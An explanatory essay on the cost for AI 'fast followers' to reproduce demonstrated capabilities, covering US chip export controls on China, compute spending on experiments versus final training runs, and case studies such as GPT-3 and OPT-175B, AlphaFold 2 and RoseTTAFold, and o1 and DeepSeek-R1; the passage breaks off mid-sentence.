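# Fast followers in AI: what it costs to reproduce a capability that someone else has demonstrated

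## What is a fast follower in AI, and what has it to do with chip export controls?

A fast follower in artificial intelligence (AI) is a developer that reproduces a capability soon after a rival, the leader, first demonstrates it. The capability might be writing working software from a description or reasoning through a competition mathematics problem. The lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower matching it. The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given date.

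The subject became political through a dispute over computer chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese developers have far less compute (the processing power used to train, test and run AI models) than American ones. In 2025 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry. The gap in investment is also wide. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, reports that Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese AI companies, plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025 alone. Yet the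 same testimony puts the best Chinese models only "several months or more" behind the best American ones.

People draw opposite conclusions from this. Critics of the controls gained a large audience in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, lost more than $600 billion of market value in one day. Many commentators in both countries took DeepSeek's efficiency as evidence that the controls had failed and that good models do not need huge numbers of advanced chips, as CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* recounts (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

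1. Chinese developers have several times less compute than American ones, partly because of the controls.
2. Their best models nevertheless trail the American ones by only months.
3. If compute decided who can build capable models, so large a shortage would produce a much longer lag.
4. So compute is not decisive, and a policy that works by withholding it fails.

Defenders of the controls accept the facts about chips and months. They deny that a shortage of compute has to show up as a long lag:

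1. Reproducing a capability that someone else has shown takes less compute, less trial and error and less time than discovering it.
2. Chinese developers have mostly reproduced capabilities that American developers showed first.
3. So a short lag is what one would expect even if compute decides who leads.
4. So withholding chips can keep China from taking the lead, even if it cannot keep China from following closely.

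James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, takes a similar position in an interview with The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site. Sanders says that pushing the frontier takes ever more computing power, while reaching any fixed level of capability takes less over time. Sanders expects China to remain a follower if the United States keeps its advantage in computing power.

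Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much a follower saves, which is easy to misjudge without knowing what developers spend their compute on.

### How developers make a model, and where the compute goes

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer first trains it on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and computer code. During this training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. The result, called a base model, has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but makes a poor assistant, because it mostly continues whatever text someone gives it.

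Engineers estimate the compute for this stage with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters used for each token, D is the number of training tokens, and the result is in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token. Training a model of that size on 10 trillion tokens would take about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 actually took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

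Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers show it examples of good answers, and often train it further on human judgements of which of two answers is better. Much of this stage is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task such as a mathematics problem or a programming job, a checker scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts, including the many that fail. Developers also have to build the tasks and the checkers, which takes staff time as well as chips.

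Then people use the model, and each use costs compute again. Engineers call this inference. By the same rule of thumb, producing one token takes about 2 × N operations, a third of what learning from one token took. It follows that once users have drawn three times as many tokens from a model as it learned from, serving them has consumed as much compute as the whole of general training. For the model in the example that point comes at 30 trillion tokens. (The rule leaves out the extra work that very long documents cause, so it is only a rough guide.)

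Epoch AI reports that most compute spending at AI developers goes to experiments, which are separate from these stages and test whether a new algorithm works and whether it still works at a larger scale. The followers MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which produce the models a company releases. R&D compute is the much larger total that includes final training runs, experiments, failed runs and the generation of synthetic data, which is training text that models write.

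Confusion between the cost of the final training run and the total cost of development did a lot to inflate the reaction to DeepSeek. The company's paper on V3, the model on which it built R1, gave a training time of 2,788,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H800. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million, which was widely reported as the price of catching up with OpenAI. CSIS also cites an estimate by the consulting firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had spent $1.63 billion on chip servers. That figure isn't directly comparable with the cost of one run, because servers last for years and are used for many projects. But the $5.576 million leaves out everything DeepSeek spent on learning which run to do. Nathan Lambert, a machine learning researcher whom CSIS quotes, calls the final run alone "a very unhelpful way to estimate actual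 cost".

A follower can skip part of this work. It can start from another company's open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, and do no general training of its own. It can also use distillation, which now means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and a third Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, of distilling Claude on a large scale. Chan considers such campaigns serious but does not think they fully explain Chinese progress, because distillation improves a model only up to a point and Chinese developers have also published real innovations.

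### What counts as catching up

Both camps base their arguments on a lag of some months. A lag always refers to a particular thing that the follower has matched, and people often confuse four such things.

A developer can reproduce a method without producing a model as capable as the original. Researchers at American universities reproduced some of the results in DeepSeek's V3 and R1 papers soon after publication, according to CSIS. Such a reproduction shows that the technique works for other developers, and it can be done on a small model.

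Matching a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, is different from reproducing a capability, and a model can nearly match another on one benchmark but trail far behind on a second. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a far smaller model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The small model scored 92.8% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, against 97.3% for R1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it scored 49.1% against 71.5%.

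General usefulness is harder to measure, because people use models for more kinds of work than any test covers. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do well on the benchmarks their makers aimed at and less well elsewhere. OpenAI's smaller "mini" models often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts. User votes don't fully measure general usefulness either. In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do quite a bit worse on some benchmarks.

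Finally, a developer may have a model as good as the leader's and still be unable to supply it to many users, because each new customer adds to the compute needed for inference. Chip controls can restrict this compute too, since the same chips train and run models. A company can partly avoid this limit by publishing its model's weights, which lets other people run the model on hardware they pay for themselves. Chan gives this as one reason why Chinese models have spread so widely among developers abroad. Airbnb's customer service agent, for instance, relies heavily on Qwen.

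### What the American controls restrict

The first US controls on AI chips, in October 2022, covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and the speed of the connections between chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower connections, including the H800, and sold them legally until the US government tightened the thresholds in October 2023. Other rules keep China from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines. The US still bans sales of the best American AI chips to China, but in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirms that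 exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are going. Chinese developers could still rent American chips over the internet, so in November 2026 the bureau announced a rule on data centres in third countries, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify their end users, and chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face additional licensing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Exporters have 90 days to obtain the new licences, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Congress may add further restrictions. The chair of the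 Senate Banking Committee has backed a set of chip measures for the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). One of them would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

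American rules are only part of the reason for the Chinese shortage. Beijing also limits imports of the H200, because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. Around 600,000 of the chips sat in Hong Kong in November 2026 while the Chinese government withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without saying why. Chinese start-ups also have much less capital than their American rivals. Using the gap in compute to measure the controls therefore overstates their effect, at least for the period since January 2026.

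### The strategy that commentators call "fast follow"

Some Western commentators think China is following deliberately. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives the fullest account of this strategy, which it divides into three parts. First, China works to match American chip production, which the post estimates will take about ten years. Second, China accepts weaker models in the meantime, but uses smuggled chips and stolen or borrowed advances to stay one or two years behind when it might otherwise be four or five. Third, it deploys AI faster than the United States in factories, drones, robots and weapons, on the theory that a somewhat older model in wide use is worth more than a newer one that answers questions in a data centre.

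This description comes from outsiders. The blog attributes the label to "some observers" and says that its account of the race rests mostly on personal conversations. Chan supports much of the description without using the label. In Chan's reading, Chinese policymakers care less about building a machine with general human-level intelligence than about spreading AI through manufacturing, health care and government. But Chan attributes this partly to a shortage of chips and capital, which makes it look less like a free choice. China's official aims also seem more ambitious than following. The national AI strategy of 2017, which CSIS quotes, called for major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025 and for some technologies to reach "a world-leading level". DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, describes the company's mission as research in pursuit of artificial general intelligence.

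People also use the phrase to mean different things. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy group, told The Cipher Brief that DeepSeek's "fast follower" strategy suits cheap, standardised applications. In this sense, it is a business model that a company anywhere might adopt. Sanders uses the phrase for the position of a country whose rival has more compute. The difference matters for chip policy because it affects what Chinese developers would do with additional chips. They might mostly use them to serve more customers if they follow because it is good business, but some could try to reach the frontier if a lack of compute is what keeps them from leading.

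## Why should reproducing a known capability cost less than discovering it?

A follower starts with information that the leader had to gain through failed experiments. It knows that the capability can be achieved because the leader has demonstrated it publicly, even if the method stays secret. It often knows roughly how, from papers, rumours or the behaviour of the leader's model. The leader's results also give it a target, so it can recognise when an attempt falls short and stop searching once one succeeds.

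Leading companies act as though even hints are valuable to their rivals. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave outside evaluators access to internal evidence, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions show what Anthropic believes, but not how much a rival would have saved.

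### A search among 20 approaches

Suppose a developer wants a model with some new capability and can think of 20 approaches. Each test of an approach takes one unit of compute. There is a 30% chance that exactly one of the 20 works and a 70% chance that none does. The developer tests them in random order and stops if one works. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes progress in AI software similarly, with researchers coming up with ideas and using compute to test which ones work.

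If one of the 20 approaches works, it is equally likely to be anywhere in the order, so the developer tests (20 + 1) / 2 = 10.5 approaches on average, including the successful one. If none works, the developer tests all 20.

| What the developer knows | Calculation | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the list of 20 | (0.3 × 10.5 + 0.7 × 20) / 0.3 | about 57 |
| One of the 20 works | (20 + 1) / 2 | 10.5 |
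| One of a particular four works | (4 + 1) / 2 | 2.5 |

The top row divides by 0.3 because only 30% of such programmes succeed, so the cost of each success has to include the failures. For every programme that succeeds, about 2.3 others try all 20 approaches and find nothing, at a total cost of nearly 47 units. A follower saves exactly this amount by knowing that the capability exists. A leader that finds the capability spends 10.5 units on that project on average, the same as a follower without hints. Comparing those two projects alone would therefore show no saving, because the leader's extra cost comes from the projects that failed.

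A demonstration can also affect whether anyone tries. If the capability is worth 30 units, a search before the demonstration has an expected return of 9 units and an expected cost of 17.15, so a sensible developer would not attempt it. After the demonstration, the same search returns 30 units at an expected cost of 10.5.

These figures depend heavily on how doubtful the capability seemed beforehand. If developers had given it an 80% chance, the cost per success before the demonstration would be 15.5 units, and the demonstration would save only a third of that. At 10%, the cost would be about 190 units. So an existence proof saves a lot for a surprising capability but little for one that everybody expected to arrive with the next larger model.

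The bottom row also assumes the hints are right. If the shortlist of four has a one-in-five chance of missing the working approach, the follower sometimes has to try the other 16, and its expected cost rises from 2.5 to 4.5, which is still less than half of 10.5.

The example assumes success is obvious, so it leaves out the value of knowing when to stop. But an approach may work only partly, and a developer with nothing to compare it with can't tell whether a better one is further down the list. A developer that tests the whole list to make sure spends 20 units, while a follower that has the leader's score as a target spends 10.5.

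A leader in a hurry could test all 20 approaches at once, which takes one round and 20 units of compute. A follower with a good shortlist of four can also finish in one round, with a fifth of the compute. This is a simple version of the defenders' argument about chips, since a large shortage of compute causes no delay in this example.

Some approaches take more compute to test than others, and the amount needed for the most demanding ones is growing. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements to general training used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, and estimated the compute needed to develop each one. Among those that needed significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. A follower that can skip such a test therefore saves more compute than it would have a few years ago.

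### The four-minute mile

People often explain the effect of an existence proof with the story of the four-minute mile. Roger Bannister was the first to run a mile in under four minutes, in May 1954. John Landy did it the following month and many others came later, supposedly because Bannister had shown that it was possible. Epoch AI makes the same comparison for cases where one AI developer makes a breakthrough and others, now sure that they can do it too, work hard to reimplement it.

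The story is weaker evidence than it sounds. Landy had already come within a few seconds of four minutes, and might have broken the barrier that summer whatever Bannister did. Two runners who improve in parallel will get similar results at about the same time even if neither inspires the other, and so will two AI developers who are already working on the same idea. To judge whether a demonstration spurred a follower, we would need to know what the follower was doing before it. Some followers may have started only afterwards, and the case that the demonstration spurred them is much stronger.

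The analogy also understates how much an AI follower usually saves. Bannister's run at most removed Landy's doubt, which corresponds to the drop from 57 units to 10.5 in the search example. Landy still had to run the same distance and needed just as much training. An AI follower can usually also read what the leader publishes and study how the leader's model behaves.

Epoch AI itself doubts that such effects can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Even a follower that understood the whole method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would use those months to move ahead. The leader can also adopt a follower's improvements, especially if the follower publishes its models.

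### What developers spend on exploration

How much a real follower could save depends on how much of the leader's compute went into search. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates this for OpenAI and two Chinese followers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI). The dollar amounts in the last column are calculated from the paper's totals and shares.

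| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final training runs | Final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The Chinese totals come from documents that both companies filed for their stock-market listings in January 2026. The cost of the final runs is an estimate. For each released model, Denain and Wu took the number of operations in its training and converted it into money:

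cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves. Denain and Wu put it at 15% to 35% for general training and lower for reinforcement learning. They assumed a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and ran 50,000 simulations with values drawn from ranges like these. Because companies pay for training months before they release a model, they counted models released one quarter after the spending period.

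The cost estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on Nvidia's H800 costs about $2.2 million. It costs $5.6 million with the least favourable values in the ranges and $1.2 million with the most favourable. Denain and Wu say the error bars on all three shares are wide.

OpenAI's total is also uncertain. It rests on press reports of documents that investors saw in September 2024, before the year was over. According to Epoch AI, the reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years" for accounting purposes. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion of research spending in 2024. If the period was three years, the final runs' share drops to about 8%. If OpenAI spent only $1 billion on research compute in 2024, the share rises to 12%.

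The cost of GPT-4.5, the largest final run in OpenAI's figure, is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip per hour, the run could have cost anywhere from $130 million to $1.2 billion, although all three numbers are unlikely to fall at the same end of their ranges.

The estimate of final training runs' share of MiniMax's total depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is too low, because it excludes Hailuo's final runs but still counts the experiments that led to them in the total.

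Exploration's share is also larger in dollars than in operations, because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Jobs fail, and chips sit idle between them. The totals are already old, and the shares may have shifted since. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone, twice what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in all of 2024. Better figures could come from the stock-market filings of more AI companies, and from disclosures such as Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how the company allocates its compute.

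Still, it would take very large errors to turn the final runs into the bulk of the spending at any of these companies.

### The follower's bill

The shares can be turned into a simple estimate of what a follower pays. Let f be the final run's share of the leader's R&D compute, and let s be the part of the leader's exploration that the follower has to redo. If the leader's total is 1, the follower pays f for its own final run and (1 − f) × s for exploration:

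cost ratio = f + (1 − f)s

The copying gain is the inverse of this ratio. It is the factor by which learning from the leader reduces the follower's costs. For a leader like OpenAI in 2024, f is about 0.1.

| Exploration redone (s) | Cost ratio | Copying gain | Final run as a share of the follower's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 10 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 5.3 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.8 | 18% |
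| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 10% |

A follower that redoes a tenth of the exploration spends about a fifth of what the leader spent, and one that redoes half of it spends more than half. Under this formula, a follower can't spend less than the cost of the final run. A follower with a tenth of the leader's R&D compute could reproduce everything the leader did in the same period only if it made no mistakes and tested nothing. But the formula assumes that the final run costs both developers the same. A follower that starts from an open-weight model or trains on a rival's outputs can also shrink the final run, and one that waits can use better chips and methods.

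The formula also overstates the cost of discovery, because it counts all of the leader's exploration toward the capability that the follower copies. Developers use what they learn from experiments in later models too, including models they haven't planned yet. OpenAI's accounts reflect this by spreading research compute over several years. Suppose a leader spends $10 million on a final run and $90 million on exploration, and half of the exploration is useful only for later models. The capability then cost $55 million to discover. A follower that redoes a tenth of the relevant exploration pays $14.5 million, which is 26% of the leader's cost, and its copying gain is 3.8 instead of 5.3.

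Fast growth in spending makes this problem worse. A model released this year depends partly on last year's experiments, which cost much less in total than this year's. Dividing the cost of this year's final training runs by this year's R&D spending therefore overstates the exploration behind them. Denain and Wu's one-quarter shift corrects only a small part of this overstatement.

A follower that skips the leader's exploratory experiments also doesn't learn what the leader learned from them. If it wants to go beyond the copied capability, it may have to pay for some of those experiments itself.

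### Do followers explore less?

If copying saves exploration, final training runs should take up a larger share of a follower's R&D compute than of a leader's. Denain and Wu make this prediction and find mixed results. MiniMax used 22.6% of its R&D compute on final runs, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI, which fits the prediction. Z.ai's share was 12.3%, only slightly higher than OpenAI's.

If OpenAI's 9.6% is typical of a leader and the followers only copied, the formula and these shares imply that MiniMax redid about 36% of the exploration, for a copying gain of 2.4, and that Z.ai redid about 76%, for a gain of 1.3. Neither company is close to the 53% share that the table gives for a follower that redoes a tenth of the exploration.

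I would not lean on these numbers, a careful reader might say, and there are good reasons for that.

MiniMax's lead over Z.ai mostly disappears once Hailuo is left out. MiniMax's total may also be too low. Another Epoch AI table lists $142 million of R&D compute for just the first three quarters of 2025, while Denain and Wu list $141 million for four quarters. If the missing quarter cost as much as the others, MiniMax's share for final runs falls to about 17%. Z.ai's total covers only the fees it paid to outside providers and omits its own hardware, so its true share is probably below 12.3%.

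Even exact shares would be hard to interpret. A follower with a fixed budget might copy a method cheaply and spend the savings on original research or its next model, and its accounts would then look much like a leader's. MiniMax's high share might come from copying, which would fit Anthropic's accusation that the company trained on more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, or from the expense of training video models. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, but it does count against the idea that Chinese followers get by with almost no exploration.

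### Imitation in other industries

In 1981, Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first empirical study of imitation costs, which covered 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies in the north-eastern United States. According to Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, rivals had already imitated 34 of the products, and the innovating companies estimated what it would take to imitate the other 14. On average, imitation cost 65% as much as the original innovation and took 70% as long.

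The cost ratio varied widely between products. For about half of them, it was either below 0.40 or above 0.90. For about one product in seven, imitation was no cheaper than innovation. Mansfield attributes many of these cases to know-how that the innovator had gained from long experience with related products. Patents don't disclose this know-how, and rivals couldn't easily get it.

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) found a similar pattern in a larger survey, *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*. They asked 650 research managers in 130 industries what it typically cost to duplicate a competitor's innovation, as a percentage of the innovator's R&D cost. For a typical unpatented product, the median answer was half or less in 67 of the 127 industries with usable answers. For a major unpatented product, this was true in only 18 industries, and the most common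 answer was 51% to 75%. Duplicating a major unpatented product took one to three years in most industries, while a typical one usually took less than a year. These are managers' opinions, and answers within the same industry varied a lot.

The managers also rated ways of learning about a rival's technology on a scale from 1 to 7. Independent R&D scored highest, at 5.0 for products, slightly ahead of taking the rival's product apart. This suggests that imitators in many industries had to do a good deal of their own research to understand what they were copying, and so that s in the formula is well above zero. Levin and colleagues also found that only three to five firms could typically duplicate a major innovation, so few firms could benefit from a low cost of imitation.

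A ratio of 0.65 means a copying gain of about 1.5, far below the 5.3 in the more generous example for AI. Much of the difference probably comes from what Mansfield counted. His costs included factories, equipment and the start of manufacturing and marketing, which an imitator has to pay for much as the innovator did. If these made up half of the innovator's costs, an imitator that paid them in full and spent 30% as much as the innovator on the rest would have a ratio of 0.65.

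For an AI company, the nearest equivalent is the compute that serves its users. OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Copying a method doesn't reduce the inference compute a follower needs to serve as many people as the leader with a similar model. Such a follower's total compute would be about 60% of the leader's if it redid a tenth of the exploration, and 78% if it redid half. Mansfield and his colleagues found an average of 65% across their 48 products, which is between these two estimates.

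## What did it cost to reproduce earlier AI breakthroughs?

Mansfield could ask companies what their imitations had cost, but for AI we have only a handful of cases in which outsiders have estimated both the leader's and the follower's costs, some very roughly. In most of these cases the follower paid less. We can't easily tell how much of the saving came from copying, because any given capability gets cheaper every year anyway.

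### GPT-3

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. The paper explained how the company had built the model, but OpenAI kept the weights private and sold access to the model. Ben Cottier traced what other developers did next in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies that the think tank Rethink Priorities published in 2022.

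How long the followers took depends on what counts as matching GPT-3. DeepMind finished training a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3. Other companies announced models of about GPT-3's size from May 2021. Cottier counts a model as a "replication" only if it has the same architecture as the original, is trained from scratch and scores within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. Meta was the first developer to attempt this deliberately and succeed, publishing OPT-175B in May 2022, about 23 months after GPT-3.

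| | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | OPT-175B (Meta) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) | 7.1 |
| All compute, including experiments | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) | 8.2 |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people | 2.3 |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days | 1.2 |

The dollar figures are Cottier's estimates, with 90% intervals in brackets.

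Better chips explain most of the fall in the cost of the final run. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100. Meta used its successor, the A100, which rented for a similar price and was at most six times as efficient. A sixfold gain in efficiency would leave a factor of only about 1.2 of the sevenfold saving unexplained, while a threefold gain would leave a factor of 2.4. Better software may account for some of the remainder. By 2022 Meta could use free tools, such as Nvidia's Megatron-LM, to spread a training run across many chips.

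A follower that skips experiments should use less compute on top of its final run than the leader did. Cottier puts total compute at 4.1 times the final run for GPT-3 and 3.5 times for OPT-175B, but these similar ratios can't show whether Meta saved on experiments, because neither was measured. Cottier assumed for both companies that a project's total compute is about three times its final run, with a range of two to five, based on intuition and one expert's opinion.

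The assumption greatly affects the result. GPT-3 cost almost 18 times as much as OPT-175B if OpenAI's total cost was five times that of its final training run and Meta's was twice, but less than three times as much if those multiples are swapped. Even a multiple of five may be too low for a leader. Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI in 2024 imply a multiple of about ten, although they cover all of the company's research that year rather than a single project.

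The GPT-3 case offers some evidence on the value of an existence proof. According to Rethink Priorities, publicity about what GPT-3 could do sped up the followers more than any other factor. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips. They lagged mainly because they hadn't realised how useful such a model would be, or how predictably language models improve with scale. Cottier estimates that without OpenAI's papers, it would have taken about six more months (range 1 to 18) for anyone else to discover either GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it.

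DeepMind had begun to scale up its language models before GPT-3 appeared, so Gopher is a less clear example of fast following than its seven-month lag suggests. John Landy was similarly close to four minutes before Bannister's run. One of Gopher's developers told Cottier that GPT-3 gave the project an extra push inside the company. Google's AI laboratories had comparable resources but paid less attention to scaling, and took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3.

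Rethink Priorities found that compute was the main obstacle for developers with less money, followed by a shortage of people with the right expertise. Data was cheap by comparison, with GPT-3's raw training text costing an estimated $660,000 to produce. Cottier found no GPT-3-class model released in the two years after GPT-3 by a university, a very small company or an independent group working alone, even though they knew such a model was possible and had most of the recipe.

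### AlphaFold 2

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. In late 2020 it won CASP14, a competition to predict protein structures that have not yet been made public. DeepMind did not publish a full description until 15 July 2021, the same day that a small academic team led from the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, its own attempt to predict protein structures.

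The team had worked from an outline of AlphaFold 2's design. According to Epoch AI, it knew that the system turned sets of related protein sequences directly into a structure, that it used attention (a mechanism that lets a neural network relate each part of its input to the others), and that its last stage handled rotations of the protein consistently. The team did not know the detailed architecture, the error measures that DeepMind had trained the system to reduce, or the training techniques.

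RoseTTAFold came close without matching the original. The TM-score measures how well a predicted shape fits the real one, with 100% for a perfect fit. On the CASP14 proteins RoseTTAFold averaged 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 averaged 90.2%, so the copy fell short of a perfect score by about twice as much. (Epoch AI read both numbers off a chart.)

Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, about half of AlphaFold 2's 3 × 10²¹. RoseTTAFold trained on 64 V100 chips for four weeks, and Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation. The estimate also implies a top speed of about 30 trillion operations a second for each chip, but Nvidia rates the V100 at up to 125 trillion in the mode designed for training neural networks. If RoseTTAFold was trained in that mode at the same utilisation, it took nearly 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, about twice as much as AlphaFold 2.

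Even if the lower estimate is right, using half the compute for a worse result isn't necessarily a saving, because DeepMind might also have reached 80% with half the compute. Epoch AI guesses that AlphaFold 2 made better use of its compute overall. The case is stronger evidence about time, since an academic team got most of the way to AlphaFold 2's performance in about seven months, with an outline of the method and a modest number of chips.

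### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI previewed o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. The company said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to think before answering, and that scores rose with more training and longer thinking. It did not publish the method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model in November and released R1 in January 2025, four months after the o1 preview.

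DeepSeek-R1 came close to matching OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek reported scores for both models on 11 benchmarks, and o1 did better on six of them, according to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*. Developers tend to publish comparisons that favor their own models, so o1 was probably still somewhat better overall.

Epoch AI puts the training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, a tenfold difference. The two estimates are of very different quality. The figure for o1 is a guess, which assumes that OpenAI started from its earlier model GPT-4o and added little compute. The figure for R1 rests mostly on details that DeepSeek published:

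1. R1's base model, V3, used 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. By the 6 × N × D rule, that took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
2. The first round of reinforcement learning had about 8,000 steps. If each step used 1,024 questions and 64 attempts at each question, with about 4,000 tokens per attempt, the model produced 2.1 trillion tokens.
3. Generating each token and learning from it took about eight operations per parameter, which comes to roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

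DeepSeek did not give the numbers of questions or attempts for R1, so Epoch AI used numbers from the company's earlier work. Epoch AI estimated that all the additional training for R1 cost about $1 million.

That estimate turned out to be too high. In September 2025 DeepSeek published its own figure of $294,000 in the journal *Nature*, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. It had used 512 H800 chips, according to heise online's *Deepseek-R1*. At $2 per chip-hour, $294,000 would pay for 147,000 chip-hours, or about 12 days on all 512 chips.

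The $294,000 covers only the step from V3 to R1. Adding the $5.576 million for V3 brings the total to about $5.9 million, of which the reasoning training makes up 5%. Neither the $294,000 nor the V3 figure includes experiments, staff or chip purchases.

People also misjudged R1's cost because of its price. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Epoch AI attributes most of this gap to OpenAI's profit margin.

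Other developers followed o1 almost as quickly. Google released an experimental reasoning model in December 2024, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason at length before answering, in February 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks into a single scale, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2.22 and o1 scored 2.28. The best models were improving by about 0.55 a year, so this gap equals about six weeks of progress.

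Release dates are a poor guide to how long the work took. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had reasoning working about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. But OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before the announcement, which would make the true lag longer than the public one.

### GPT-2 for $73

In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 Google TPU v3 chips for a week, which cost about $43,000 at the rental prices of the time. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who runs an open-source training project called nanochat, beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests with a model that took three hours to train on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The run cost about $73, nearly 600 times less than GPT-2, which means the cost fell by a factor of 2.5 a year on average. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's figures.

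Nobody would call Karpathy a fast follower, since he came seven years later. But if someone had compared only the two bills, the case would look like an enormous advantage from copying. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* breaks down an earlier stage of the same fall, from roughly $50,000 in 2019 to $672 for a version that Karpathy trained in 2024:

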